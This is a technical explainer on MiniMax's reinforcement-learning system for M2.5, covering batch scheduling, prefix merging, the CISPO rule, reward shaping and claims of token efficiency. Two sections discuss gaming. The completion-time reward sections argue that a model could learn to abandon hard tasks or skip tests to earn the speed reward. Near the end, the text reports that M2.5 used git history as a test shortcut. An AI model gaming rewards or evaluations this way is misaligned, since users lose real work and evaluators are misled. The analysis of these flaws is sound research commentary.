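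If each update needs five attempts, a greedy rule would build the first update from attempts 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, which all took ten minutes or less. Windowed FIFO builds it from attempts 2, 3, 1, 5 and 6, which include the 90-minute repair. No attempt can be used before an older one that is more than two places ahead of it in the queue. The mix of tasks in each update therefore stays close to the mix MiniMax queued, and easy tasks keep their share of the training without dominating the early updates.

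The drawback is that the train engine sometimes has to wait. Some attempts also become outdated because the model may have changed several times since it produced them, so the learning rule has to correct for the difference.

MiniMax gives 0.3N as an example window size, where N is the number of attempts in the queue. For ten attempts, that is the window of three in the table, and for 1,000 it would be 300. A larger window leaves less hardware idle but strays further from the original order. MiniMax writes that 0.3N stays close to strict order while substantially reducing idle time, but gives no measurements.

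Baidu's engineers built such a rule into their own system and compared its speed with that of a version without a window. *LoongSage* reports that the window raised throughput by 4.5% over 100 training steps, so keeping the attempts roughly in order didn't slow training down. The test was small, with a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 processors. Its tasks were maths problems with answers of at most 20,000 tokens, which probably vary much less in duration than an agent's work. The comparison covered only speed, not whether a model learns better with a window.

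*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another large language model, describes the same bias at the start of training, when only short attempts have had time to finish. To correct it, the developers generate several batches of attempts before the first update, sort them into groups by length, and draw one attempt from each group for every batch. This controls the mix of lengths directly, whereas Forge controls it only through the order of the queue.

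*VenusRL* (2026) describes a system that deliberately favours short attempts, and argues that this is less harmful than it seems. If the system limits how far generation can run ahead of training, new short attempts eventually stop arriving, and training uses the long ones. This is a good answer to the worry that training would never use the hard tasks. But MiniMax is concerned about the order of tasks, and such a limit could still allow a batch of easy tasks followed by a batch of hard ones.

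### Processing shared text only once

Neighbouring samples are nearly identical because each contains a complete request. The tenth request in the calendar task repeats everything in the ninth and adds one reply and one tool result. Training on each sample separately means processing the same text repeatedly.

Forge avoids this with prefix-tree merging. The train engine joins samples that begin with the same text into a tree, with the shared text as the trunk and the different continuations as branches. It processes the trunk once and blocks each branch from using text in the other branches. It then separates the samples again and calculates each one's contribution to the update. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as without merging, because what the model computes for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) described the same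 idea four months before the Forge post, under the name "Trie Packed Training".

In the release post, MiniMax credits the method with an "approximately 40x training speedup". A simple calculation shows what that requires. Suppose each of $T$ turns adds $c$ tokens. The first sample then has $c$ tokens, the second $2c$ and the last $Tc$. Without merging, the train engine processes

$$c + 2c + \dots + Tc = \frac{cT(T+1)}{2}$$

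tokens. With merging, it processes each of the $cT$ distinct tokens once. The saving is the first number divided by the second, or $(T+1)/2$. Ten turns give a factor of 5.5 and 30 turns give 15.5. A factor of 40 takes 79 turns.

Real attempts are less regular. Long instructions at the start increase the saving, because every sample repeats them. If they are 20 times as long as the text that one turn adds, the saving reaches a factor of 40 after 64 turns. Clearing the context reduces the saving. If the harness discards the history every 20 turns, the factor stays near 10.5 however long the attempt is.

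A factor of 40 seems possible for coding tasks, given M2.5's token counts. MiniMax reports that the model used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, about 18 times its context window, so most of those tokens must be text that the harness sent repeatedly. If 88,000 of an attempt's 3.52 million tokens were distinct, the factor would be 40.

Other studies suggest smaller speedups. In *HARTS*, Meng, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested merging at the Chinese company Ant Group, with each turn as a separate sample, as in Forge. On SWE-bench tasks, their system processed updates about 10.4 times as fast with merging as without it. In *Tree Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined Claude Code's attempts at software tasks and found examples in which 28% to 88.7% of the tokens were repeats. Merging can speed up training by a factor of at most 1/(1 − overlap), which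 is 1.4 for 28% overlap and 8.8 for 88.7%. A factor of 40 would require 97.5% overlap. However, the baseline in *Tree Training* repeated fewer tokens than Forge's because it made a separate sample only where an attempt's history branched.

The choice of baseline also affects MiniMax's figure. When a harness only ever adds text, a system can train on the whole attempt as one sequence, which already processes each token only once. Part of the factor of 40 therefore comes from removing repeated work that Forge creates by treating every turn as a separate sample. Forge treats turns separately so that it can train on agents that rewrite their history.

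The calculation above also counts tokens, not wall-clock time. Merging speeds up the updates but doesn't reduce the time agents spend generating text and waiting for tools. Meng and colleagues cite measurements in which updates took 40% to 58% of the training time when samples overlapped heavily. Even at 58%, making updates 40 times as fast would make the whole process only about 2.3 times as fast if generation and updates took turns. In Forge they run at the same time, so the gain depends on which of the two is slower. In the technical report, MiniMax changed its wording to "up to" 40 times, and it makes sense to read the figure as a best case for the updates alone.

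Forge also uses two techniques to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, small extra modules predict the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which takes less time than producing them one by one. Because training keeps changing the main model, MiniMax continually retrains the modules to match it. Forge also saves the results of processing earlier text in a cache that its machines share. It chooses among machines by balancing the wait at each one against the work of moving the saved results there. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that such caching is especially valuable for coding agents, because many attempts reuse the same code and tool history. MiniMax doesn't report how much time either technique saved.

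### What MiniMax has not published

MiniMax hasn't published Forge's code or the size of the cluster it ran on. The company gives the daily volume of samples but not their average length or how long training lasted, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation M2.5's training took.

MiniMax has also published no ablations of Forge, such as comparing windowed FIFO with a greedy rule, or training in hundreds of harnesses with training in one. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Forge's particular design made M2.5 a better model or mainly let MiniMax do more training in the same time. LoongSage's public code includes a version of windowed FIFO, so outsiders can run the first comparison, but only with their own tasks and models.

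## The learning rule and the rewards

The train engine uses each finished attempt to make a small change to the model's weights. The rewards determine which replies the change should encourage, and CISPO, the learning rule, determines how strongly.

### Steps, samples and credit

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* models an agent's work as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task as a series of states and actions. Each state $s_t$ is the content of the context window, and each action $a_t$ is one complete reply. The environment carries out any request in the reply and returns an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a test. The next state is then

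$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{trans}}(s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The function $f_{\text{trans}}$ can be any rule for updating the context, including those Forge applies to white-box agents. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Calling the process Markov is a simplification, because a test's result also depends on files in the container that the model may never have opened.

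Because the harness and its context management count as part of the environment, each pair $(s_t, a_t)$ can serve as a separate training sample. But a single pair doesn't show whether the reply was good. Opening the date reader's source file at turn 3 might waste time or lead to the repair, and only the tests at the end can show which. MiniMax therefore calculates credit over the whole trajectory and then assigns it to the individual pairs. Tool results belong to the next state, not to any action, so they affect what the model learns to do, but the model doesn't learn to produce them.

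### The CISPO formula

For each task, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts. CISPO changes the weights $\theta$ so as to increase

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n_1+\dots+n_G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\operatorname{sg}(\hat{w}_{i,t})\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\,\log\pi_{i,t}\right],$$

where

$$\hat{w}_{i,t} = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{i,t}}{\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}},\; 0,\; 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right).$$

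The technical report misprints the outer sum, which should run over the attempts from $i=1$ to $G$, as it does in the version of the Forge post MiniMax published on its website. The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks and over the groups of attempts at them.
- $n_i$ is the length of attempt number $i$ in tokens.
- $\pi_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token number $t$ of attempt $i$, given the task and the attempt's earlier tokens. $\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the same token's probability under the older version that made the attempt.
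- $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than a baseline. It is negative if they went worse.
- $\hat{w}_{i,t}$ is the importance weight, the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The clip function replaces any ratio above the cap, $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, with the cap itself.
- $\operatorname{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the weight as a fixed number when calculating the update.

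Changing the model's weights along the gradient of $\log\pi_{i,t}$ makes the token more probable. The update multiplies each token's gradient by $\hat{w}\hat{A}$, which reverses its direction if the advantage is negative, and averages the results.

The importance weight corrects for the attempts coming from an older version of the model. If the current model is three times as likely as the older one to produce a certain token, that token would appear about three times as often in fresh attempts, so it gets a weight of 3. CISPO caps the weights because a few tokens with huge weights could otherwise dominate the update. The cap introduces a slight bias, since the capped tokens count for less than they should.

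The formula would fail without the stop-gradient. If training could also change the weight $w$, the update for a token below the cap would be scaled by $w(1+\log\pi_{i,t})\hat{A}$ instead of $w\hat{A}$. The term in brackets is negative for any token with a probability under about 37%, so training on a good attempt would make that token less likely.

Dividing by the total number of tokens weights every token equally, so long attempts count for more than short ones. If one attempt has 10,000 tokens and another has 90,000, the second supplies 90% of the terms in the sum. This caused trouble in M1, the earlier reasoning model for which MiniMax invented CISPO. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), failed attempts grew longer much faster than successful ones as MiniMax raised the length limit. Negative updates from the failed attempts accumulated in the later parts of the text, which became garbled.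 MiniMax's response included changing how it averaged over attempts and lowering CISPO's cap. It hasn't said whether it made the same changes for M2.5.

MiniMax wrote the formula for a model that gives one long answer to one question. For an agent, the text before a token is the current state plus the part of the reply written so far. This may be quite different from the original task followed by everything the model has written since. In the formula, $t$ counts tokens, whereas in the decision process it counts replies. Presumably all tokens in a reply share that reply's advantage.

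### What happens to a word like "wait"

MiniMax developed CISPO because of a problem with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used learning rule from 2017. For each token, PPO increases

$$\min\left(w\hat{A},\; \operatorname{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right),$$

where $w$ is the ratio of probabilities before any clipping. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which allows ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

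Suppose a model working on a maths problem writes "wait", corrects a mistake and finds the right answer. When it wrote "wait", the model gave the word a probability of 0.01. Training then uses the same batch of attempts for several updates, and the first few raise the probability to 0.03, so the ratio is now 3. If the advantage is 1, the expression above is the smaller of 3 and 1.2, which is 1.2. That is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the word contributes nothing to the remaining updates from this batch.

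With CISPO, the token "wait" still contributes to the update. If the cap were 2, for example, its weight would fall from 3 to 2, and its contribution would be multiplied by 2.

PPO's limit applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it allows much smaller absolute increases for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 cannot reach it, because even a probability of 1 would give a ratio of only 1.11. In its experiments for M1, MiniMax found that the tokens losing their gradient were often words such as "however", "recheck" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. MiniMax reused each batch for 16 rounds of updates, and these words typically stopped contributing to the gradient after the first round.

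The two rules also differ when a token appears in a bad attempt. The table gives the strength of the push in each of the four cases, again with a cap of 2.

| Advantage | Change in probability | Ratio | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | 0.03 to 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 | 0.03 to 0.01 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

PPO stops updating a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction, whereas CISPO keeps learning from every token but limits the weight of each update. This limit also applies when a token has become more likely despite having a negative advantage, a case where PPO has no limit.

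PPO's stopping rule is meant to prevent one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. CISPO lacks that protection. If the probability of "wait" rose from 0.03 to 0.10, its weight would still be 2 and the same attempt would keep pushing the probability up. CISPO's cap also applies to each token separately, so nothing in the rule explicitly keeps a whole sequence coherent, as *ARLArena* (2026) notes. However, PPO's method is biased, which *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) attributes to clipping that removes updates on one side only. The paper adds that large weights can amplify noise once the clipping is removed, and a cap on the weights limits that noise.

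Another remedy, used in ByteDance's DAPO method, is to keep PPO's rule but raise its upper limit. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the effect as giving low-probability actions more room. MiniMax found this remedy less effective with 16 rounds of updates, probably because a rare word can soon reach the higher limit too.

MiniMax hasn't published the cap it used for M2.5, and the choice affects which weights are reduced. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as negotiators, used a cap of 5. With that cap, "wait" in the example would keep its full weight of 3.

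It is also unclear how much this mechanism helped M2.5. MiniMax first observed the problem when it applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had not yet been trained to imitate example answers, and found it especially severe in M1's unusual architecture. M2.5 has a more conventional architecture and had already been trained on many reasoning traces, so words like "wait" were probably less rare when reinforcement learning began. In the release post, MiniMax instead says it kept CISPO because it makes training stable for large mixture-of-experts models. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites an outside comparison in which CISPO performed best among the recent methods tested.

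### Rounding errors and abnormal attempts

CISPO depends on accurate probabilities, and the rollout engine and the train engine calculate them with different code. When MiniMax first trained M1, the reward barely rose. Its engineers compared the probabilities the two engines gave to the same tokens and found a correlation of only about 0.9, though the probabilities should have been identical.

Suppose the rollout engine gives "wait" a probability of 0.010 and the train engine, with the same weights, gives it 0.013. If the formula takes the old probability from the rollout engine, the ratio is 1.3 before any training has happened. CISPO would count the word 30% too heavily, and PPO would leave it out of the update.

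The engineers checked the network layer by layer and traced the error to the last layer, which converts the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some of the numbers there were large, and the engines stored them with too few digits. Switching this layer to 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to increase. In its January post, MiniMax calls this fix and the cap on importance weights the two main points of its method, and says the method stayed largely the same through M2.1.

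When an agent's tool times out or returns thousands of lines of unreadable output, the model may write things it would hardly ever write otherwise. MiniMax found that attempts with tools were more extreme and more often had abnormal statistics, which can make the updates unstable. For the M2 models, it therefore filters out the attempts furthest from the norm. It also uses multiple importance sampling, a general technique for weighting data from several sources, such as several versions of a model.

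MiniMax gives no threshold for the filter and no figure for how many attempts it removes. The filter is somewhat at odds with CISPO, which MiniMax designed to keep learning from unlikely words. An agent that recovers inventively from a broken tool also produces an unusual trajectory, and a strict filter would prevent the model from learning from it.

M1 had a similar safeguard against repetition. Once a model starts repeating itself, it gives each next token a probability close to 1, so MiniMax stopped any attempt in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99. The rule might suit a coding agent less well, since copying out a long file could trigger it. MiniMax doesn't say whether it kept the rule for the M2 series.

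### Three rewards added together

An attempt can contain thousands of actions and up to 192,000 tokens, and a single pass or fail at the end is little information to spread over all of them. MiniMax therefore adds up three rewards at each step:

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}.$$

The performance reward, $r_t^{\text{perf}}$, measures the result of the task, such as whether the repaired add_months function passes its tests. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the other two rewards relative to it.

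The process reward concerns how the model behaves while it works on a task. MiniMax penalizes replies that mix languages, for example by drifting from English into Chinese, and tool requests in the wrong format. It makes sense to penalize these mistakes separately, because an agent can make them and still pass the tests, and the performance reward would then reinforce them along with everything else the agent did.

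The technical report also mentions rewards for "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps". This is the only part of the published reward that might directly encourage planning, and MiniMax doesn't explain what counts as well structured or what judges it. If every such step added to the reward, the model would have a reason to take more steps than the task needs. For example, at 0.01 per step, an attempt with 30 well-structured steps would receive a bonus of 0.3, while one with 10 would receive 0.1.

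MiniMax's Forge post and technical report give slightly different accounts of the rewards. The formula in the post adds only the speed and performance rewards, without coefficients, although the text below it also describes the process reward. The fuller formula in the technical report is probably closer to what MiniMax did, but it isn't specific to M2.5.

### A reward for finishing sooner

If only correctness counts, a model has no reason to prefer a quick solution to a slow one. MiniMax adds a completion-time reward to change this:

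$$r_t^{\text{speed}} = h\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right).$$

$T_{\text{completion}}$ is the wall-clock time the attempt took and $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference time. The shaping function $h$ turns their ratio into a reward that falls as the attempt takes longer.

Suppose the calendar library supports three versions of Python, and a repair has to work on all of them. Testing it on one version takes five minutes, and the rest of the job takes another five. Two attempts find the same correct repair. The first requests one test at a time and waits for each result before requesting the next. The second requests all three in a single reply, and they run at the same time.

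MiniMax hasn't published $h$, $\beta$ or the reference time, so this example assumes $h(x) = \max(0, 1 - x/2)$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference time of 20 minutes. It also leaves out process rewards.

| | Tests in sequence | Tests in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time relative to the reference | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speed reward before weighting | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Performance reward | 1 | 1 |
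| Total reward | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Difference from the average | −0.025 | +0.025 |

Without the speed reward, both attempts would score 1. If the baseline is the group's average, both would have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the speed reward, the update favours the actions in the parallel attempt. Over many tasks, the model should become more likely to request independent tests together.

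The strength of this effect depends on whether MiniMax divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as it did for M1. That division would stretch the two advantages in the table to −1 and +1, the same as for a pair in which one attempt succeeds and the other fails. When every attempt in a group is correct, even a tiny $\beta$ would then make differences in speed affect the update as strongly as success and failure do in such a pair. The formula for the M2 series doesn't include this division, so the effect there should stay proportional to $\beta$.

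The reward depends on how long a task takes rather than how many tokens the model uses. At 100 tokens per second, M2.5's faster serving speed, cutting 3,000 tokens of reasoning saves 30 seconds, while running the tests in parallel saves ten minutes. The reward therefore mostly encourages better tool use when tools are slow, and shorter reasoning mainly when they are fast. This matters for MiniMax's claim that the training made the model reason efficiently, because a model can finish much sooner without shortening its reasoning.

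An agent can also save time in a less desirable way, by testing its repair on only one version of Python. This attempt also finishes in ten minutes, and if the repair is correct, it gets the same reward as the parallel attempt. Skipping tests lowers the reward only when those tests would have caught a mistake.

Wall-clock time is also noisy, because an attempt takes longer when the rollout engine is busy, even if the model does the same work. Comparing attempts that ran at about the same time would remove some of this noise, but MiniMax doesn't explain how it chose the reference time. It could be an average for the group, a fixed time for each task, or the time an earlier model needed.

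### Whether failed attempts earn the speed reward

MiniMax also doesn't specify whether an attempt has to succeed to earn the completion-time reward. The company writes in its technical report that the reward should lead to solutions that are "both correct and efficient", which suggests that failed attempts don't earn it. But the formula just adds the three rewards together, and if it is taken literally, a fast failure would still be rewarded for its speed.

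With the same illustrative values as before, suppose a serious attempt at a hard task takes at least 40 minutes and succeeds 10% of the time. Its speed reward is zero, so its expected reward is 0.10. An agent that gives up after one minute has a relative time of 0.05 and a speed reward of $0.2 \times 0.975 = 0.195$. Giving up would earn almost twice as much as trying, and training would teach the model to give up on any task of this kind where its chance of success is below 19.5%. If only successful attempts earned the speed reward, giving up would earn nothing and a serious attempt would still have an expected reward of 0.10.

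The danger would be far greater with the formula in the Forge post, which has no $\beta$ to shrink the speed reward. Giving up would then score 0.975, and a serious attempt would be better only if it were nearly certain to succeed. A model trained that way would be useless, and M2.5 isn't, so MiniMax must limit the speed reward somehow. It may use a much smaller $h$ than in this example, or give the speed reward only for successes. Even a small speed reward could do harm on the hardest tasks, where the chance of success is also small.

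### Reward-to-go

A reply can't affect rewards that came before it. MiniMax therefore credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, a quantity called the reward-to-go. It defines the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{p=t}^{T} r_p - B_i,$$

where $T$ is the last step and $B_i$ is the baseline.

Suppose an agent makes 30 replies, and the fourth contains a badly formatted tool request that brings a penalty of 0.1. The repair passes its tests at the end and receives a reward of 1. Replies 1 to 4 then have a reward-to-go of 0.9, and replies 5 to 30 have 1. The penalty doesn't reduce the credit for later replies, but it does reduce the credit for replies 1 to 3, which may have had nothing to do with the mistake.

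Reward-to-go can make credit more precise only through the process rewards, because only they arrive during an attempt. Performance and completion time are known only at the end. If MiniMax gives those two rewards at the last step, they add the same amount to every reply's total, so they don't distinguish a useful reply from a pointless one in the same attempt. MiniMax says reward-to-go makes credit more precise and reduces noise, but it would change nothing without process rewards, which the formula in the Forge post leaves out. The model would then have to learn which replies matter by comparing many attempts.

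The technical report contains a second formula for reward-to-go:

$$G_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{T}\gamma^{\tau-t}\, r_\tau.$$

Here $G_t$ is the reward-to-go at step $t$, and $\tau$ counts the steps from $t$ to the end. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two formulas agree only if $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. MiniMax doesn't give the value of $\gamma$.

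A $\gamma$ only slightly below 1 would have a large effect on long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the end of a 30-step attempt is worth 0.75 at the first step. In a 300-step attempt, it is worth only 0.05. An agent that plans may write a specification in its first few replies, before it starts coding, and the benefit may not appear until hundreds of steps later. Discounting would make it much harder for the final result to reinforce that habit. If planning did emerge from the rewards, as MiniMax suggests, $\gamma$ is more likely to have been 1 or very close to it.

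The baseline is also unclear. The report describes $B_i$ as "computed over trajectory $i$", but the baseline must also use information from outside that attempt. Suppose the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt. The undiscounted reward-to-go is then 1 at every step, and so is its average over the attempt. Subtracting this average would make the advantage zero at every step, so the model would learn nothing from succeeding. The outside information is most likely the results of the other attempts in the group, as it was for M1.

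### Training on several kinds of task at once

An agent that trains only on coding may get worse at mathematics or ordinary conversation, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, when an agent trains on one field after another, progress in the current field can undo progress in the previous one. MiniMax therefore mixes the fields from the start. The technical report lists four: reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general tasks. The Forge post lists three, with coding apparently included among the agent tasks.

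This was a change from M1. MiniMax started M1's reinforcement learning with only those tasks that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding, and gradually added general ones. The M2 models also trained in stages, but every stage included all four fields. From one stage to the next, MiniMax adjusted three things:

1. The proportions. Early stages had more reasoning and general tasks, and later ones had more coding and agent tasks.
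2. The maximum context length. It grew at a different pace in each field, so that the model could learn to make decisions in short tasks before it attempted long ones.
3. The difficulty. Early stages had a broad mix of easy and hard tasks, and later ones concentrated on hard tasks.

The third adjustment keeps the tasks useful as the model improves, because the model learns little from tasks it always solves. MiniMax removed easy problems for the same reason when it extended M1's training to longer answers. But with harder tasks, more attempts are likely to fail, and a speed reward for failures would do the most damage on those attempts.

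MiniMax has published no proportions, context lengths or measures of difficulty for any stage of the M2 series. It gave more detail for M1, whose output limit it raised from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in five steps. It moved to the next step when the model's longest answers approached the current limit and the model's predictions had stabilized. MiniMax presumably applied similar criteria to M2.5.

MiniMax writes that mixed training improved the model's reasoning, its results in every field and the user experience. It has published no comparison with a model trained on one field at a time. The mixture also makes the effect of the environments harder to isolate. A model that learned to check its work on maths problems may do the same when it repairs software, so part of M2.5's skill as an agent may come from tasks that involved no tools.

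## Speed, tokens and search rounds

MiniMax compares M2.5 with M2.1 on coding tasks and web search as evidence that training made M2.5 reason efficiently. The coding comparison reports per-task averages on SWE-bench Verified.

| | M2.1 | M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | −5% |
| Time | 31.3 minutes | 22.8 minutes | −27% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took 22.9 minutes, and MiniMax puts its cost per task at about ten times M2.5's.

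The time per task fell from 31.3 minutes to 22.8, a reduction of 8.5 minutes, or 27%. MiniMax correctly describes M2.5 as "37% faster" because it could finish 37% more tasks in the same period, but the phrase is easy to misread as a 37% cut in time. If time had fallen only in proportion to tokens, M2.5 would have taken 29.6 minutes, so most of the saving probably came from something other than using fewer tokens.

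For its SWE-bench scores, MiniMax ran the models in Claude Code on its own infrastructure, replaced Claude Code's default instructions, and averaged four runs. The times presumably come from the same runs, but MiniMax doesn't report how much the runs differed. Four runs of 500 problems make 2,000 attempts per model, so luck in individual attempts should mostly average out and is unlikely to explain the 8.5-minute difference. A busy server could explain the difference, because it slows every attempt in a run. The average time of each run would help show whether this happened.

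### What the 3.52 million tokens contain

M2.5 can have written only a small share of these tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the faster of the two speeds MiniMax sells, a single stream produces at most 136,800 tokens in 22.8 minutes. That is under 4% of 3.52 million, and the true share must be lower because the model spends part of the time waiting for tools. At the slower speed of 50 tokens per second, the limit is under 2%.

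This calculation assumes that the model writes one reply at a time. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, which write in parallel. Even three streams running without a pause would produce less than 12% of the total.

The rest is input, mostly text the harness resends with every request. SWE-rebench, a public leaderboard that tests models on recent problems from software projects, found the same pattern in its own harness, where 90.4% of M2.5's tokens came from a cache of text processed for earlier requests.

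This repeated text includes the model's reasoning. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the harness should keep all of M2.5's earlier reasoning in the context. In an 80-turn attempt, 500 tokens of reasoning at turn 10 would therefore count once as output and 70 times as input, for a total of 35,500 tokens.

The total therefore depends heavily on the number of turns. If every turn adds the same amount of text, going from 79 turns to 77 lowers the total by 5%, which is nearly the whole difference between M2.1 and M2.5. The model could save two turns by combining a few tool requests, without shortening its reasoning. mlabonne attributes the drop to M2.5 planning before it codes. That is possible, but a 5% change in a count of mostly repeated text is poor evidence for it.

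A drastic cut in reasoning would probably have lowered the token total by far more than 5%, since any reasoning the model skips is also absent from every later request. Longer tool results could have offset the savings, however. To tell, we would need separate counts of input and output tokens, which MiniMax hasn't published.

### Three ways to save 8.5 minutes

A simple equation helps to separate the three causes MiniMax names, which are task decomposition, token efficiency and serving speed:

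$$T = \frac{N}{v} + W,$$

where $T$ is the time for a task, $N$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $v$ is the number it writes per second, and $W$ is the time for everything else, mainly running tools and processing input. Token efficiency lowers $N$, and faster servers raise $v$ and may also shorten $W$. Better decomposition can lower $W$, for example by running independent tests at the same time, and it can lower $N$ by avoiding unnecessary steps.

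Suppose M2.5 writes 51,000 tokens per task at 100 tokens per second. The table shows three hypothetical versions of M2.1 that would each take 31.3 minutes. The times are real, but the other numbers are invented to fit them.

| | Tokens written | Tokens per second | Writing | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 51,000 | 100 | 8.5 min | 14.3 min | 22.8 min |
| M2.1 with slower servers | 51,000 | 50 | 17.0 min | 14.3 min | 31.3 min |
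| M2.1 with longer replies | 102,000 | 100 | 17.0 min | 14.3 min | 31.3 min |
| M2.1 with slower tool use | 51,000 | 100 | 8.5 min | 22.8 min | 31.3 min |

MiniMax favours the tool-use explanation, crediting "improvements in capabilities such as parallel tool calling". The completion-time reward gives some reason to expect such improvements. But slower servers for M2.1 would explain the figures equally well, and MiniMax advertises M2.5's serving speed in the same post without giving M2.1's. Longer replies from M2.1 are the least likely explanation, because writing twice as much should also have made its token total much larger.

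An operator can serve the same weights faster, without further training, by paying more per token. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that generating text on one Nvidia system costs $0.06 per million tokens at 43 tokens per second for each user, and $0.09 at 62 tokens per second. On an AMD chip, the cost rises from $0.09 to $0.13.

M2.1's serving speed would therefore be the most useful missing number. Outsiders could also compare M2.1 and M2.5 without it by running both on the same machines. MiniMax has published the weights of both models, and they have the same architecture, so they should generate tokens at about the same speed. Any remaining difference in time would come from how the models behave.

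That test still wouldn't show that the completion-time reward was responsible, because M2.5 could also have learned to make parallel tool calls from better examples in supervised fine-tuning. Isolating the reward's effect would require a comparison with a copy trained without it, and MiniMax hasn't published one.

An agent may also finish early because it found the answer in a project's git history, the record of past changes, rather than because it reasoned better. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, found that M2.5 had used git history as a shortcut in its tests. It is unknown whether this affected MiniMax's timings.

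### Fewer rounds of search

On web search tasks, MiniMax reports that M2.5 got better results than M2.1 with about 20% fewer rounds. The tests included BrowseComp, Wide Search and RISE, an internal benchmark of questions from human experts in which the agent also operates a web browser. Serving speed can't affect the number of rounds, so the drop in rounds is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the run times are.

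MiniMax doesn't define a round, but it is presumably one reply from the model followed by the results of the tool requests in that reply. If so, an agent that sends ten searches two at a time, rather than one at a time, needs five rounds instead of ten. It finishes sooner but runs the same number of searches.

A higher success rate can also lower the average number of rounds by itself, because an agent usually stops when it finds the answer and keeps going when it doesn't. Suppose both models need 20 rounds for a question they can answer and stop after 60 on the others. If M2.1 answers half the questions, it averages 40 rounds. If M2.5 answers 70%, it averages 32, which is 20% fewer, even though it needs just as many rounds as M2.1 on any question both can answer. Comparing rounds only on questions both models got right would remove this effect.

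All three benchmarks used the search harness from *WebExplorer*. The BrowseComp rule deletes the history at 30% of the context window. A model that writes slightly less or opens fewer long pages may find the answer just before a deletion and avoid starting again, so the saving in rounds could be smaller in a search tool that summarizes the history instead.

### Output tokens and run times in outside tests

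Artificial Analysis measures reply length more directly. It runs each model on the same collection of tests, the Intelligence Index, and counts only output tokens, including reasoning. The table combines Artificial Analysis' February figures with those from its *MiniMax M2.7* (2026). The other models are Chinese open-weight models from the same period.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens | Cost of running the index |
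|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 40 | 58 million | not given |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42 | 56 million | $125 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 61 million | not given |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 167 million | not given |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 89 million | $371 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 110 million | $547 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50 | 87 million | $176 |

M2.5 was concise for its level, using a third as many tokens as GLM-4.7 for the same score. But M2.1 was already about as concise, so the changes MiniMax made for M2.5 can't explain this. At most, M2.5 used about the same number of tokens slightly more effectively, since it scored two points higher than M2.1.

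The larger change may have come earlier. Artificial Analysis (2025) described the original M2 as "very verbose", tied with Grok 4 as the wordiest model it had tested. The index has changed since then, so M2's result can't be compared directly with M2.1's.

M2.7 reversed the trend, using 55% more output tokens than M2.5. MiniMax's technical report describes the completion-time reward as part of the method for the whole series, so M2.7's training probably included it. If so, the reward doesn't reliably keep replies short.

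Many questions in the index need no tools, and a model could write less on coding tasks without writing less on those. SWE-rebench measured coding separately, with 57 problems from February 2026. M2.5 used 2.33 million tokens per problem there, including repeated input, which put it in the middle of the open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 used 1.54 million, GLM-5 2.22 million and DeepSeek V3.2 3.06 million. The best closed models used far fewer, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.30 million and GPT-5.4 at 0.77 million. M2.7 used 2.98 million, 28% more than M2.5. SWE-rebench didn't run M2.1 on these problems, so it provides no independent check of the 5% saving.

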